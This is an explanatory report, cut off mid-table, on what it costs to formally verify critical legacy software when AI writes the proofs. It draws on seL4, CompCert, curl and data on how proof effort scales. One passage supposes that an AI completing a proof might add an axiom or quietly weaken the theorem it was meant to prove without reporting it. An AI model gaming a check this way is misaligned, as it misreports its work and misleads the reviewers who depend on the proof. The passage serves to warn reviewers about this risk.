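# The cost of formally verifying the world's critical legacy software with AI

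## What formal verification is and how much software there is to verify

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement, in logic, of what the program must or must not do. Researchers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols this way. Most companies, including makers of medical devices and aircraft, have not adopted the method because the proofs took highly trained people years to write (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). Nearly all the software that banks, governments and phones depend on is therefore unverified. Much of it is legacy software, which is code already in use that was written without verification in mind, often in C, C++ or COBOL. AI systems can now write many of the proofs, which may change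 what it would cost to verify this software.

Developers normally rely on testing, which means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Tests can miss bugs, however. *seL4*, an article by the builders of the small verified operating system kernel of that name, illustrates this with one line of C: `if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`. Two tests, x = 4 with y = 2 and x = 8 with y = 16, run every part of that line and pass. Yet the line divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0. A careful reader can spot this bug in a single line, but nobody can be sure of spotting every such bug in 100,000 lines.

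More testing helps, but it still misses flaws. One example is curl, a tool and library for transferring data over networks, which has over twenty billion installations, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Although curl had undergone years of automated testing with random inputs, the release planned for October 14, 2026 was to fix twenty-two security flaws, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

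### A function small enough to prove on paper

curl also supplies a good worked example. Its developers recently banned `strcpy`, a standard C function that copies text from one block of memory (a buffer) to another without being told the size of either. The surrounding code has to check the sizes beforehand. Over decades of edits by many people, as *no strcpy either* (2025) explains, the check and the copy drift apart, until some change between them makes the check worthless. The replacement takes the sizes as arguments. In outline it works like this:

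```
copy(dest, dsize, src, slen):
    if slen < dsize:
        copy slen bytes from src to dest
        dest[slen] = 0
    else if dsize > 0:
        dest[0] = 0
```

Here `dest` is the target buffer, with room for `dsize` bytes, and `src` holds the text, which is `slen` bytes long. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, so the function needs room for one byte more than the text.

Memory safety is the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. This function is memory-safe if, whenever `dest` points to `dsize` writable bytes, `src` points to `slen` readable bytes, and the two do not overlap, every write falls in positions 0 to `dsize` − 1 of `dest` and every read falls in positions 0 to `slen` − 1 of `src`.

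The proof has three cases. If `slen` < `dsize`, the copying fills positions 0 to `slen` − 1 and the closing zero goes to position `slen`, which is at most `dsize` − 1 because both are whole numbers. If `slen` ≥ `dsize` > 0, the only write is at position 0, which is inside the buffer. If `dsize` is 0, the function writes nothing. On a 64-bit machine, the proof covers all 2¹²⁸ combinations of `slen` and `dsize`, whatever the text contains.

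Functional correctness, the property that a program does everything its specification says, asks for more. A function that wrote a zero at position 0 and copied nothing at all would pass the memory-safety proof as long as it checked that `dsize` was above 0. To rule it out, the specification has to describe the result:

- if `slen` < `dsize`, then afterwards `dest[i]` = `src[i]` for every i from 0 to `slen` − 1, and `dest[slen]` = 0;
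- if `slen` ≥ `dsize` > 0, then afterwards `dest[0]` = 0;
- no other byte of memory has changed.

The last condition is easy to forget, and every caller depends on it. The proof grows too, because it must now cover the contents of memory as well as the positions. Suppose a loop copies one byte at a time, with a counter i. For memory safety, it is enough to show that i is below `slen` whenever the loop copies a byte. For correctness, someone has to find an invariant, a statement that holds at every pass through the loop (here, that the first i bytes of `dest` equal the first i bytes of `src`), and show that each pass preserves it. In a large program, the invariants concern data that many functions share, and the proof must show that none of those functions breaks them.

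The right specification also depends on what the function is for. One reader of the post complained that a caller cannot tell a failed copy from a copy of an empty text, since both leave a zero at position 0. Stenberg replied that the function is only for calls where the text fits, and that the fallback limits the damage if a later edit breaks that rule. On this view, the specification should require every caller to ensure that `slen` < `dsize`, and each call needs a further proof that it does. Both specifications are reasonable, and the code alone does not show which one its developers want.

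### What the proof is about, and what it takes for granted

A proof about a program needs an exact mathematical meaning for the programming language, called a formal semantics. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a factorial program that looks almost identical in OCaml and Haskell. Given 30, the Haskell version prints the correct 33-digit number. The OCaml version prints 458793068007522304, because OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap around when they overflow. The curl function provides a smaller example. Another reader objected that a negative `slen` would break it, but the C type of that argument has no negative values.

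Two families of tools produce such proofs. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof step by step, with some automation for routine steps. This method can handle any property that someone can state and prove, but it takes a lot of labour. With other tools, such as Dafny, the programmer annotates the code with assumptions, promised results and loop invariants. The tool turns these into logical goals and sends each one to an automatic solver. A solver can prove "`slen` < `dsize` implies `slen` ≤ `dsize` − 1" instantly. It may fail on harder goals, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an analysis of the practical barriers, points out that the error message often leaves it unclear whether the code, the specification or the proof approach is at fault. The user usually has to trust the solver as well, which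 is a large program.

Proofs also differ in whether they cover a program's source code or its compiled instructions. The original seL4 proof covered the C source code and assumed that the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions, was correct. A machine-code proof covers the compiled instructions, so a compiler bug cannot undermine it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves properties of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, down to the bytes of the compiled file. But such a proof holds for only one compiled file. curl runs on 28 processor architectures, and a machine-code proof for one of them would not cover the other 27.

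A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. For xv6, this includes Rocq's checker and a mathematical model of the whole computer (processor, shared memory and devices). Such models can be wrong, and during the work Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one bug in the processor model, which the body responsible for the RISC-V instruction set had adopted as its own. They also found eleven bugs in xv6.

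### Why an AI that nobody trusts may write the proofs

Finding a proof can take years of trial and error, but checking one is mechanical. The proof checker, a small part of the proof assistant, confirms that each step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from earlier steps. It rejects a faulty proof whether a language model or an expert wrote it. A rejected proof from a model wastes some computing time, and the model has to try again. Kleppmann concludes that proof writing is among the best uses of language models, since it doesn't matter if they make things up in a proof.

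When AI reports a flaw in code, a person has to judge whether it is real. In May 2026, curl's developers received a report by Mythos, an Anthropic model, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the project's security team spent hours on the list and accepted one as a vulnerability. By contrast, a checker can verify a formal proof that code lacks a certain kind of flaw, though people still have to read what the theorem actually states.

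When a proof checker accepts a proof, it confirms only that the theorem as written follows from the declared axioms. In notes on proofs about a virtual machine called SP1, the Ethereum Foundation warns that a theorem is only as trustworthy as its axioms, and that anything can be proved from a contradictory axiom. The SP1 proofs declare four axioms. An AI trying to complete a proof could add a fifth or, without reporting it, weaken the statement it was meant to prove. Reviewers therefore have to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, but they can skip the proof.

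How much reading this saves depends on how long the theorem's statement is. Anthropic reports that its model Claude produced a complete checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, so a reviewer has very little left to inspect. A web browser's specification would be enormous, and a reviewer would have to understand all of it.

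If the argument holds, the supply of experts no longer has to determine what gets verified. Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs of this kind about software. Even ten times that number would be a tiny workforce for the amount of code in question, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says human effort has always been the field's bottleneck. Experts are still needed, but the scarce skill is shifting from writing proofs to deciding what they should establish. An early trial, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Claude could complete many complex steps but needed a human "project manager". Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to inspect their agents' proofs, but they laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the specifications.

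### The size of the target

Line counts give a first idea of how much software there is to verify, but they depend on what is counted. The Linux figures below come from *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, for which sk ran four counting tools on one snapshot of the kernel. The browser figures come from Open Hub's *Managed Projects* and its Firefox page. SQLite, a database library built into phones and browsers, publishes its own count, as does curl on its *Project status dashboard*. For COBOL, the business programming language of the 1960s, Increment's *It’s COBOL all the way down* (2018) reports figures given by two large owners of COBOL code.

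| Codebase | Lines | Date and basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.2-rc1 | 43.2 million, of which 32.4 million code | June 2026, all files | sk |
| Chromium (basis of Chrome) | 38.7 million | undated, code | Open Hub |
| Firefox | 44.7 million, of which 32.7 million code | undated, 47 languages | Open Hub |
| SQLite | 155,800 | May 2023, code | SQLite |
| libcurl (curl's library) | 145,748 | January 2026 | curl |
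| Bank of New York Mellon, COBOL | 343 million | 2012, in active use | Increment |
| US Social Security Administration, COBOL | about 60 million | 2014, in production | Increment |

Other counts run higher: *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts Chrome at about 50 million lines.

The Linux total overstates what any one machine runs. Most of the growth comes from drivers, the code for particular pieces of hardware. The driver for AMD graphics chips has about 6.35 million lines, many of them generated tables. About 28 million of the kernel's code lines are in C source and header files. Between version 7.1 and this snapshot of 7.2, the kernel gained about 563,000 lines, including comments and blank lines, which is more than three times the size of curl. *A curl 2025 review* (2025) reports that libcurl grew by only about 100 lines in all of 2025. libcurl then shrank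 by more than 3,000 lines in January. C and C++ make up little more than a third of Firefox's code. The rest is mostly JavaScript, HTML, Rust and Python, so a proof about the whole browser would need a semantics for each language and for how they interact.

Nobody knows how much COBOL there is. A survey commissioned by Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, estimated that more than 800 billion lines were in daily use, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Reuters' figure in 2017 was 220 billion. According to a reader's account in Slashdot's *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (2021), an older figure of 200 billion probably comes from a 1997 survey of 421 companies, all of them mainframe owners, whose results the surveyors scaled up to the entire world. Figures for single institutions are more reliable, and still large. The one bank in the table had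 about ten times as much code as Linux has now.

COBOL is also hard to verify. Each vendor's dialect needs its own formal semantics, and researchers who attempted one in the 1990s said it covered 40 percent of the language. The people who understand the programs are retiring. FedScoop, which covers US government technology, cites Treasury systems written in COBOL and assembly language, for which fewer and fewer specialists remain. Replacing such systems is also slow. In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office singled out ten critical federal systems for modernization, and agencies had finished three by February 2025 (GAO, 2025).

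### The parts of the bill

For a language that already has a semantics and proof tools, the cost of verifying one program is a sum:

total cost = specification + proof + checking + integration + upkeep

Specification means deciding and writing down what the program should do, including its assumptions about its callers and hardware. Proof means finding an argument that the checker accepts, whether the payment goes to people or to an AI provider. Checking includes the computing time to run the checker and the time people spend reviewing the theorem and the rest of the trusted base. Integration means getting the verified code into the product and into use, with the same interfaces, acceptable speed and a build process that its maintainers accept. Upkeep recurs for as long as the program changes, because a new feature can break old proofs or require a new specification.

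Cheaper proofs reduce only one part of the cost of verification. If proof made up 80 percent of a project's cost, an AI that wrote proofs for free would cut the total to a fifth, and a better AI prover couldn't reduce it further. The following sections examine each part of the cost, starting with proofs that people wrote by hand.

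## What hand-written proofs cost: seL4 and its successors

Most claims about the cost of formal verification go back to seL4, a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can expose everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps only the bare minimum in the kernel and runs the rest, including device drivers, as ordinary programs. A team at NICTA, an Australian research organisation, and the University of New South Wales completed the first proof of seL4 in July 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle.

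### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, about 4,900 lines of Isabelle, states what each system call does but not how. The executable specification, about 13,000 lines, fixes the algorithms and data structures. The team generated it automatically from a working prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language. The third is the C code, which programmers translated from the prototype by hand so that the kernel would run fast.

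*seL4* uses the scheduler, which picks the next thread to run, as its example. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any runnable thread or go idle. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues from the highest priority down and takes the first runnable thread it finds. The C code does the same with pointers and packed bit fields.

Between neighbouring levels the team proved refinement, which means that the lower level never does anything the upper level forbids. Let R(σ, s) mean that the abstract state σ and the concrete state s describe the same situation. The theorem is then:

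> If R(σ, s) holds and the concrete kernel can step from s to s′, then the abstract kernel can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

Two such theorems, one for each pair of adjacent levels, connect the C code to the abstract specification. Most of the difficulty lies in proving enough about s. For instance, the priority queues duplicate information in the threads' own records, so the proof has to show that the two always agree. This agreement is one of about 80 invariants the team proved.

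The result is much stronger than memory safety. If the assumptions hold, the kernel never overruns a buffer, follows a null pointer, leaks memory or hangs in a system call. The proof's model lets user programs do anything with the memory they can reach, so it covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. But functional correctness only means that the code follows its specification, and the specification might permit something insecure. So the team also proved security properties of the specification, including integrity and confidentiality, as reported in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2014). Integrity means that no program can change data without authority. Confidentiality means that, in a suitably configured system, one partition cannot read or infer another's data, except perhaps by measuring how long operations take.

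The 2009 proof covered 7,500 lines of C running on a single ARM processor core. It assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. About two more person-years of work removed the assumption about the compiler. An automatic tool checked, function by function, that the compiled instructions matched the meaning of the C code. With the GCC compiler at a modest optimisation setting, this worked for every function in the original proof. At the stronger setting that the team normally uses for the kernel, it worked for 214 of 266 functions.

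Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs before the proof of the C code uncovered another 144. Most of the 144 were slips such as typos and misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The seL4 team designed the kernel and its proof together, rather than verifying legacy code. They wrote the C without `goto`, unions, calls through function pointers or pointers to local variables, all of which ordinary C programs use. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly switched off, so the proof seldom has to account for one operation interrupting another. The team also made 54 changes to the C code purely to make the proof easier. The Verisoft XT project attempted the harder task of proving the functional correctness of Hyper-V, Microsoft's commercial software for running several operating systems on one machine. According to Klein and colleagues, it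 abandoned that proof and instead demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised substitute. Because the seL4 team wrote its code to be provable, verifying a legacy program of similar complexity would probably have cost more.

### Where the person-years went

Figures for seL4's effort range from 8 to 25 person-years, and all of them have some basis. A team member, Toby (2015), told users on the project's mailing list to treat the 2014 journal paper as the authority. It gives 2.2 person-years for building the kernel, with 2 for the Haskell prototype (including design, documentation and testing) and about two months for the C code. The correctness proof took another 20.5, for a total of 22.7. Of the proof effort, 9 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, 0.5 into the two specifications, 8 into the first refinement (executable to abstract specification)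 and 3 into the second (C code to executable specification).

The other numbers differ mainly in what they include. "Twenty person-years" covers the proof and its tools. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the project's summary page, gives about 25 for design, documentation, implementation and proof. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* also gives about 25, but includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. Klein assigns about 12 of the 25 to verifying the kernel, which is consistent with the journal paper's 11 for the refinements plus half a person-year for the specifications. The figure of 8 is an estimate for repeating the work on a new kernel with the existing tools, with 2 person-years to build it and 6 to verify it. Klein's earlier estimate was 8 to 10, assuming the same team.

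seL4's two refinement proofs take up 165,000 lines of handwritten Isabelle. The figure people usually quote, 200,000 lines, also includes libraries and proofs generated by a tool.

Work on invariants took about 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement, or 6.4 person-years, which is more than half the effort of both refinements combined. A UCLA team that tried to verify a secure version of Unix in the 1970s also concluded that invariants took most of the work. After five person-years, it had finished 90 percent of the specification and 20 percent of the code proofs.

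The specifications, by contrast, took little work. Fully automating the proofs would have saved 11 of the 11.5 person-years specific to seL4. That figure somewhat overstates the saving, because the first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification, and the team probably counted that work as proof. The seL4 team was also specifying its own kernel, so it could settle any doubt about what the kernel should do. Someone specifying a stranger's 30-year-old program lacks that advantage.

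To get a cost per line, divide by the 8,700 lines of C and assume 220 working days in a year:

| What the figure includes | Person-years | Person-days per line | Dollars per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, tools, specifications and proof | 22.7 | 0.57 | 362 |
| The two refinement proofs only | 11 | 0.28 | about 175 |
| Kernel and proof, if repeated with existing tools | 8 | 0.20 | 127 |

The first and last dollar figures come from Klein and colleagues. Both imply roughly $139,000 per person-year, and the middle figure is that rate multiplied by the 11 person-years of refinement. So the familiar "half a person-day per line" is right if it includes the effort spent on tools, but about double the actual figure if it doesn't.

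Klein's earlier paper put the same kernel at $700 per line for all 25 person-years, a little under $350 for the 12 person-years, and about $230 for a repeat. The effort is almost the same in both papers, but the cost of a person-year differs, and in Klein's paper it works out at around $250,000. Any dollar figure for seL4 therefore depends on an assumed salary.

Gernot Heiser, who led the research group at NICTA and co-wrote both seL4 papers, puts the cost at under $400 in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). He says this excludes the one-off investment in tools, but the journal paper's $362 includes it.

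These sums cover only functional correctness. The security proofs took another 4.1 person-years, or $78 per line by the team's estimate, and would have cost far more without the earlier work. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months because the team could prove integrity for the short abstract specification and then transfer the result to the C code by refinement. The team estimates that a direct proof about the C code would have taken ten times as long.

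### Certification and unverified kernels as yardsticks

For the most sensitive systems, the alternative to seL4's approach, which cost $362 per line, is certification under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. The industry's rule of thumb for EAL6, the scheme's second-highest level, is $1,000 per line. At that rate, a kernel of seL4's size would cost $8.7 million, compared with about $3.1 million for seL4 and all its tools.

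Potts, Bourquin and colleagues argue in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014), a white paper by NICTA and the defence contractor General Dynamics, that the cheaper route also yields better evidence. EAL6 requires a semi-formal model of the design and an informal argument that the code matches it. Even EAL7 requires formal proof only down to the low-level design, so neither level requires proof about the C code or the compiled instructions.

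This comparison deserves some suspicion. The $1,000 is a round number, which the seL4 team first misprinted as $10,000 and corrected in the 2014 paper. One vendor's estimate does support it. According to Heiser's 2016 post, Green Hills put the cost of its own high-assurance microkernel in the order of $1,000 per line. But that covered design, implementation, validation, evaluation and certification, whereas seL4's $362 covers only building and proving. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair", since certification mostly concerns security properties and its cost includes more than proof. He argues that proof is the most expensive part, and that full correctness is at least as hard to prove as any one security property. That seems reasonable, and a gap of nearly three to one leaves room for considerable error. Still, the comparison shows only that proof is cheaper than an extremely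 expensive process that almost no software goes through.

Ordinary development is the tougher standard. Pistachio, an unverified microkernel from the same family, took a team in Karlsruhe about 6 person-years. SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from line counts, gives 4 for a kernel of seL4's size. People have drawn very different conclusions from these few numbers:

- Klein and colleagues in 2014 divided the 8 person-years for a repeat by SLOCCount's 4, and concluded that verified software costs about twice as much as ordinary software.
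- Three years later, Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, put the factor at about five, which is close to what 22.7 or 20.5 divided by 4 would give.
- Heiser's 2016 post says Pistachio cost two to three times less than seL4, and adds that Pistachio's cost excludes years of later bug-hunting.
- A magazine article arrived at a factor of 25. Toby suggests that it came from setting the raw 25 person-years against about one for a very simple kernel.

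For a first verification, the recorded effort supports a factor of about four compared with Pistachio, or about six compared with the SLOCCount estimate. The factor of two is a forecast that may well be right, but it assumes experienced people, reusable tools and another kernel much like the first.

### A compiler, and systems proved with automatic solvers

CompCert, the other landmark of the period, is a C compiler written and verified in Rocq that works in about 20 passes. Its main theorem resembles seL4's in that the compiled program's observable behaviour must be something the source program allowed. The developers proved a simulation theorem for each of 15 passes and chained the theorems together. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, put the whole effort at 100,000 lines of Rocq and 6 person-years, roughly half of what seL4's refinements took. The proof leaves out the preprocessor,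 the assembler and the linker. The compiled code ran 10 to 20 percent slower than GCC's optimised code on two of the processor families CompCert supports.

CompCert's theorem allows the compiled program to do anything if the source program does something that C leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array. This matters a great deal for legacy software because CompCert, although it adds no bugs, does not remove those already in the source. The theorem also gives no guarantee for code that breaks the C standard on purpose, as seL4 does when it converts integers to pointers, a common practice in kernels. CompCert compiles seL4 after minor changes, but according to Klein and colleagues the theorem would not apply to the result. This is one reason the seL4 team built its own check of the compiled instructions.

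seL4 and CompCert relied on people guiding a proof assistant. Several later projects used Dafny and its automatic solver instead. Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2014), in *Ironclad Apps*, verified a whole stack this way, including a kernel, drivers, cryptographic libraries and four applications. Much the same group then turned to distributed systems, where several computers must stay in agreement although messages arrive late or never. In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues describe a general method and two systems built with it, a library that keeps copies of a service in step and a store for looking up data by key. They proved that both systems never give a wrong answer and also that they eventually make progress. The method and both systems took 3.7 person-years altogether, according to a 2015 review of *IronFleet*, whose author regretted that the figure did not separate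 the one-off method from the systems.

*Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes a more recent case at Amazon Web Services, a new version of the engine that decides which requests to the company's cloud may go ahead. The engineers spent four years on it and deployed it in 2024, and customers got a threefold gain in performance. The four years are calendar time for a team, so they don't give a cost per line. The company already had a working engine in Java, but the engineers found it more effective to write a new one in Dafny, with the same behaviour, than to prove the old one correct. The proof is therefore about new code, as it was for seL4, CompCert and the two Microsoft projects.

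### Why the proof-to-code ratio misleads

Few projects report how much effort their proofs took, so researchers often compare proof-to-code ratios, the lines of proof per line of program. By this measure, solver-based systems appear to have taken several times less effort than seL4. Heiser calls the ratio "a meaningless metric" in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) and illustrates his objection with a function that sorts a list of integers.

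A specification for a sorting function might require only that the output be a list of the same length as the input, in increasing order. A function that ignored the numbers in its input and returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input would exclude that function, but one that turned [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] would still pass, so the specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each addition makes the proof longer while the code stays the same. A low ratio of proof to code may therefore mean an efficient method or an undemanding specification. Conversely, a simple sorting algorithm and an intricate one can meet the same specification with very different amounts of code.

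Heiser then went back to a comparison from a published paper and obtained the underlying sizes. All are in thousands of lines:

| System | Kind of proof | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof lines per code line | Proof lines per specification line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
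| Ironclad | solver | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| "XXX" | solver | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 |
| "YYY" | solver | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

CertiKOS is another kernel, and SeKVM, like Hyper-V, runs several operating systems on one machine. Heiser withholds the names of the last two systems, which are written in Rust. The published comparison gave "YYY" a proof-to-code ratio of 7.5, but the sizes here give 2.3, so even the arithmetic behind such ratios is unreliable. seL4 has the longest specification of the six, which Heiser thinks largely explains its long proof. Dividing proof length by specification length instead of code length doesn't give a consistent ratio either, since the results range from under 5 to 68. Heiser explains that a ratio makes sense only if the two quantities grow in proportion, and earlier research on interactive proofs found that proof length grows with the square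 of the specification's length.

The table does not list effort, so it cannot show whether proofs with a low ratio took less effort. A few projects recorded both the ratio and the effort, which allows a rough test.

BilbyFS, a file system for flash memory, supports Heiser's view. His colleagues wrote it in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is correct. Verifying two of its operations took 7,500 lines of proof for 500 lines of code, a ratio of 15 to 1, which is about a quarter below seL4's. According to Heiser's 2016 post, effort fell by more than half, from 1.4 to 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, so the ratio misses most of the saving. Heiser still lists a lower ratio as one of two ways to reduce the cost of verification. He also warns that the sample is small and that effort rises steeply with size.

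seL4's own later history counts in Heiser's favour too. By 2014 its specifications and proofs had grown to 480,000 lines, for a kernel still in the region of 10,000. The ratio had more than doubled, chiefly because the team had proved more about the kernel. By the usual reading of the ratio, seL4 had become a much worse example of verification.

Within a single project, though, the ratio can be quite a good guide. The seL4 team later verified a hand-optimised route through the kernel for the most common messages between programs. Its 287 lines of C took 5,913 lines of proof and five person-months. That is 21 lines of proof per line of code and about 1.45 person-years per thousand lines, both very close to the figures for the whole kernel. The people, tools and demands of the specification, which vary between projects, were much the same for both.

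"Meaningless" is therefore a little too strong, but the drop from 19 to 4.8 between seL4 and Ironclad is still no evidence of a fourfold saving. Heiser accepts that solvers reduce labour where they work, and tentatively infers a fivefold saving from the table for specifications of equal size, but does not vouch for that figure. Heiser doubts whether solvers can cope with complicated specifications at all, and wrote in April 2025 that solver-based tools had "a snowball's chance in hell" of soon verifying something as complex as seL4. Heiser was writing about solvers such as those behind Dafny, and did not consider language models that write proofs for a proof assistant.

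The length of a hand-written proof is a better guide to the effort it takes. seL4's refinements were written at 15,000 lines per person-year, CompCert at about 17,000, and BilbyFS at around 25,000. CompCert's rate rose over time. In *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) reported 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, and the next 50,000 lines took only about 2 person-years. All of these rates are within a factor of two of one another, even though the projects used different proof assistants and verified very different programs. An estimator who knew how long a proof would be could therefore have predicted the effort fairly well. But nobody knows that length in advance, and it depends heavily on how many parts of a program can break one another's invariants.

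## How proof effort grows with the size of a program

Between 2013 and 2015, researchers at NICTA searched the records of the seL4 project for a way to predict how much effort a proof would take. They compared the kernel's code with its specifications, the size of its theorems with the length of their proofs, and the length of the proofs with the time people spent on them. Together, the results suggest that a program ten times as long takes a hundred times as much work to verify. If that holds generally, even a very fast AI prover would soon reach programs too large for it to verify.

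### Three measurements, mostly from one kernel

Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found a strong linear relationship between person-weeks of work and lines of proof in nine projects connected with seL4. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues describe the sample as six parts of the seL4 proof plus three specifications. Proof length accounts for 91 percent of the variation in effort (R² = 0.914). A second comparison, of 24 contributions by individual engineers, also found a linear relationship, but with a significantly different slope.

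Proof length rises faster than the size of the theorem. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) measured the size of a theorem's statement by counting the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly. They measured the length of its proof in lines, including the proof of every lemma, or intermediate theorem, it uses from the same project. The sample was 15,018 lemmas, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other Isabelle projects, one about a Java-like language and one about SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true. In all six, proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a theorem that depended on twice as many definitions needed about four times as much proof.

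R² for these curves ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 after the researchers excluded definitions that a lemma mentions but its proof never uses. Many lemmas contain such definitions. A lemma may name the entire kernel specification, for example, when it would hold for any specification. Without this correction, R² for seL4's confidentiality proof was only 0.15. Nobody can be sure which definitions a proof will ignore until the proof is finished, so the corrected count is better for explaining past proofs than for predicting new ones. Klein and colleagues think an expert could remove the obviously irrelevant definitions in advance.

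Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the test in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, using a public library of 215 Isabelle projects. About half fitted a quadratic curve poorly (R² below 0.5) or had too few lemmas to tell. About 50 had an R² above 0.7, and the best fits were mostly software verification projects, which gives the seL4 result some support. Even among these, however, the number multiplying the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, so two verification projects could have theorems of the same size and proofs whose lengths differ by a factor of about 300. Blanchette and colleagues concluded that statement size alone is too coarse to estimate proof size.

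Specification length rises linearly with code length. For each function in seL4's programming interface, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues counted the lines of C code and specification that the function uses. Code length had a correlation of 0.95 with the length of the executable specification and 0.92 with that of the abstract one. They also counted function points, a standard measure of software size based on requirements, from the seL4 user manual. These had a correlation of only 0.19 with code length, which could easily be chance. Wilson (2013), reviewing the study in *Formal Specifications Better Than Function Points for Code Sizing*, hoped to see it replicated on other systems. Four years later, Klein and colleagues still had little evidence from outside seL4 for either linear relationship.

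### The formula and what it predicts

Suppose a program has c lines of code. If specifications grow linearly, its specification has a·c lines for some constant a. If proofs grow with the square of that, the proof has b·(a·c)² lines. And if each line of proof takes d person-years, the effort is d·b·a²·c². A reference program with L lines that took P person-years satisfies the same equation, P = d·b·a²·L². Dividing one equation by the other removes a, b and d. If AI speeds up the work s times, a program of n lines then takes

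> E(n) = P (n/L)² / s

person-years. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses this formula with seL4 as the reference, rounded to L = 10,000 lines and P = 20 person-years. For 100,000 lines without AI (s = 1), it gives 20 × 10² = 2,000 person-years. Linear growth would give 20 × 10 = 200. A tenfold AI speed-up brings the quadratic figure down to 200 as well, which is still five years of work for 40 people even if they could divide it perfectly.

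Solving the formula for n gives the largest program that B person-years of work can verify, n = L√(sB/P). The article sets an upper limit of 7,500 person-years, based on a 2008 estimate of the work it took to write the Linux kernel. By the formula, that much work could verify about 194,000 lines without AI, 612,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one. The article rounds these down to 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million. Because the largest feasible program grows with the square root of the speed-up, a hundredfold speed-up makes it only ten times longer.

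These results depend heavily on the reference figures. Trustworthy Systems records that the original proof covered 7,500 lines of C, and using that number for L raises the estimate for 100,000 lines from 2,000 person-years to about 3,560. But 9 of the 20 person-years went into reusable tools and libraries, and that effort would not grow a hundredfold for the larger program. Using only the 11 person-years of refinement proof and all 8,700 lines of C, the estimate is about 1,450 person-years. The seL4 team's forecast of 8 person-years for a repeat, with L at 10,000, gives 800. None of these estimates includes writing the specification.

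### From lemmas to whole systems

Cancelling a, b and d is valid only if the new program has the same constants as the reference program, and Blanchette and colleagues' range of 0.07 to 21.29 makes that doubtful for b. The units don't quite match either, because the study of code measured specifications in lines and the study of proofs measured theorems in definitions. Klein and colleagues say someone still has to show that these two measures rise together.

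There is a further difficulty. The 15,018 data points are lemmas, and within each project the large lemmas build on the small ones. The quadratic curve therefore describes how proof accumulates on the way up to one system's main theorem. A forecast for a new program needs to know how the main theorems of different systems compare. The same six projects allow a rough check:

| Main theorem | Definitions it depends on (corrected count) | Lines of proof |
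|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | 57 | 21,788 |
| Java-like language | 453 | 39,821 |
| seL4 invariants | 949 | 32,214 |
| seL4 integrity | 1,083 | 8,116 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,323 | 19,579 |
| seL4 executable specification refines abstract specification | 1,746 | 67,856 |

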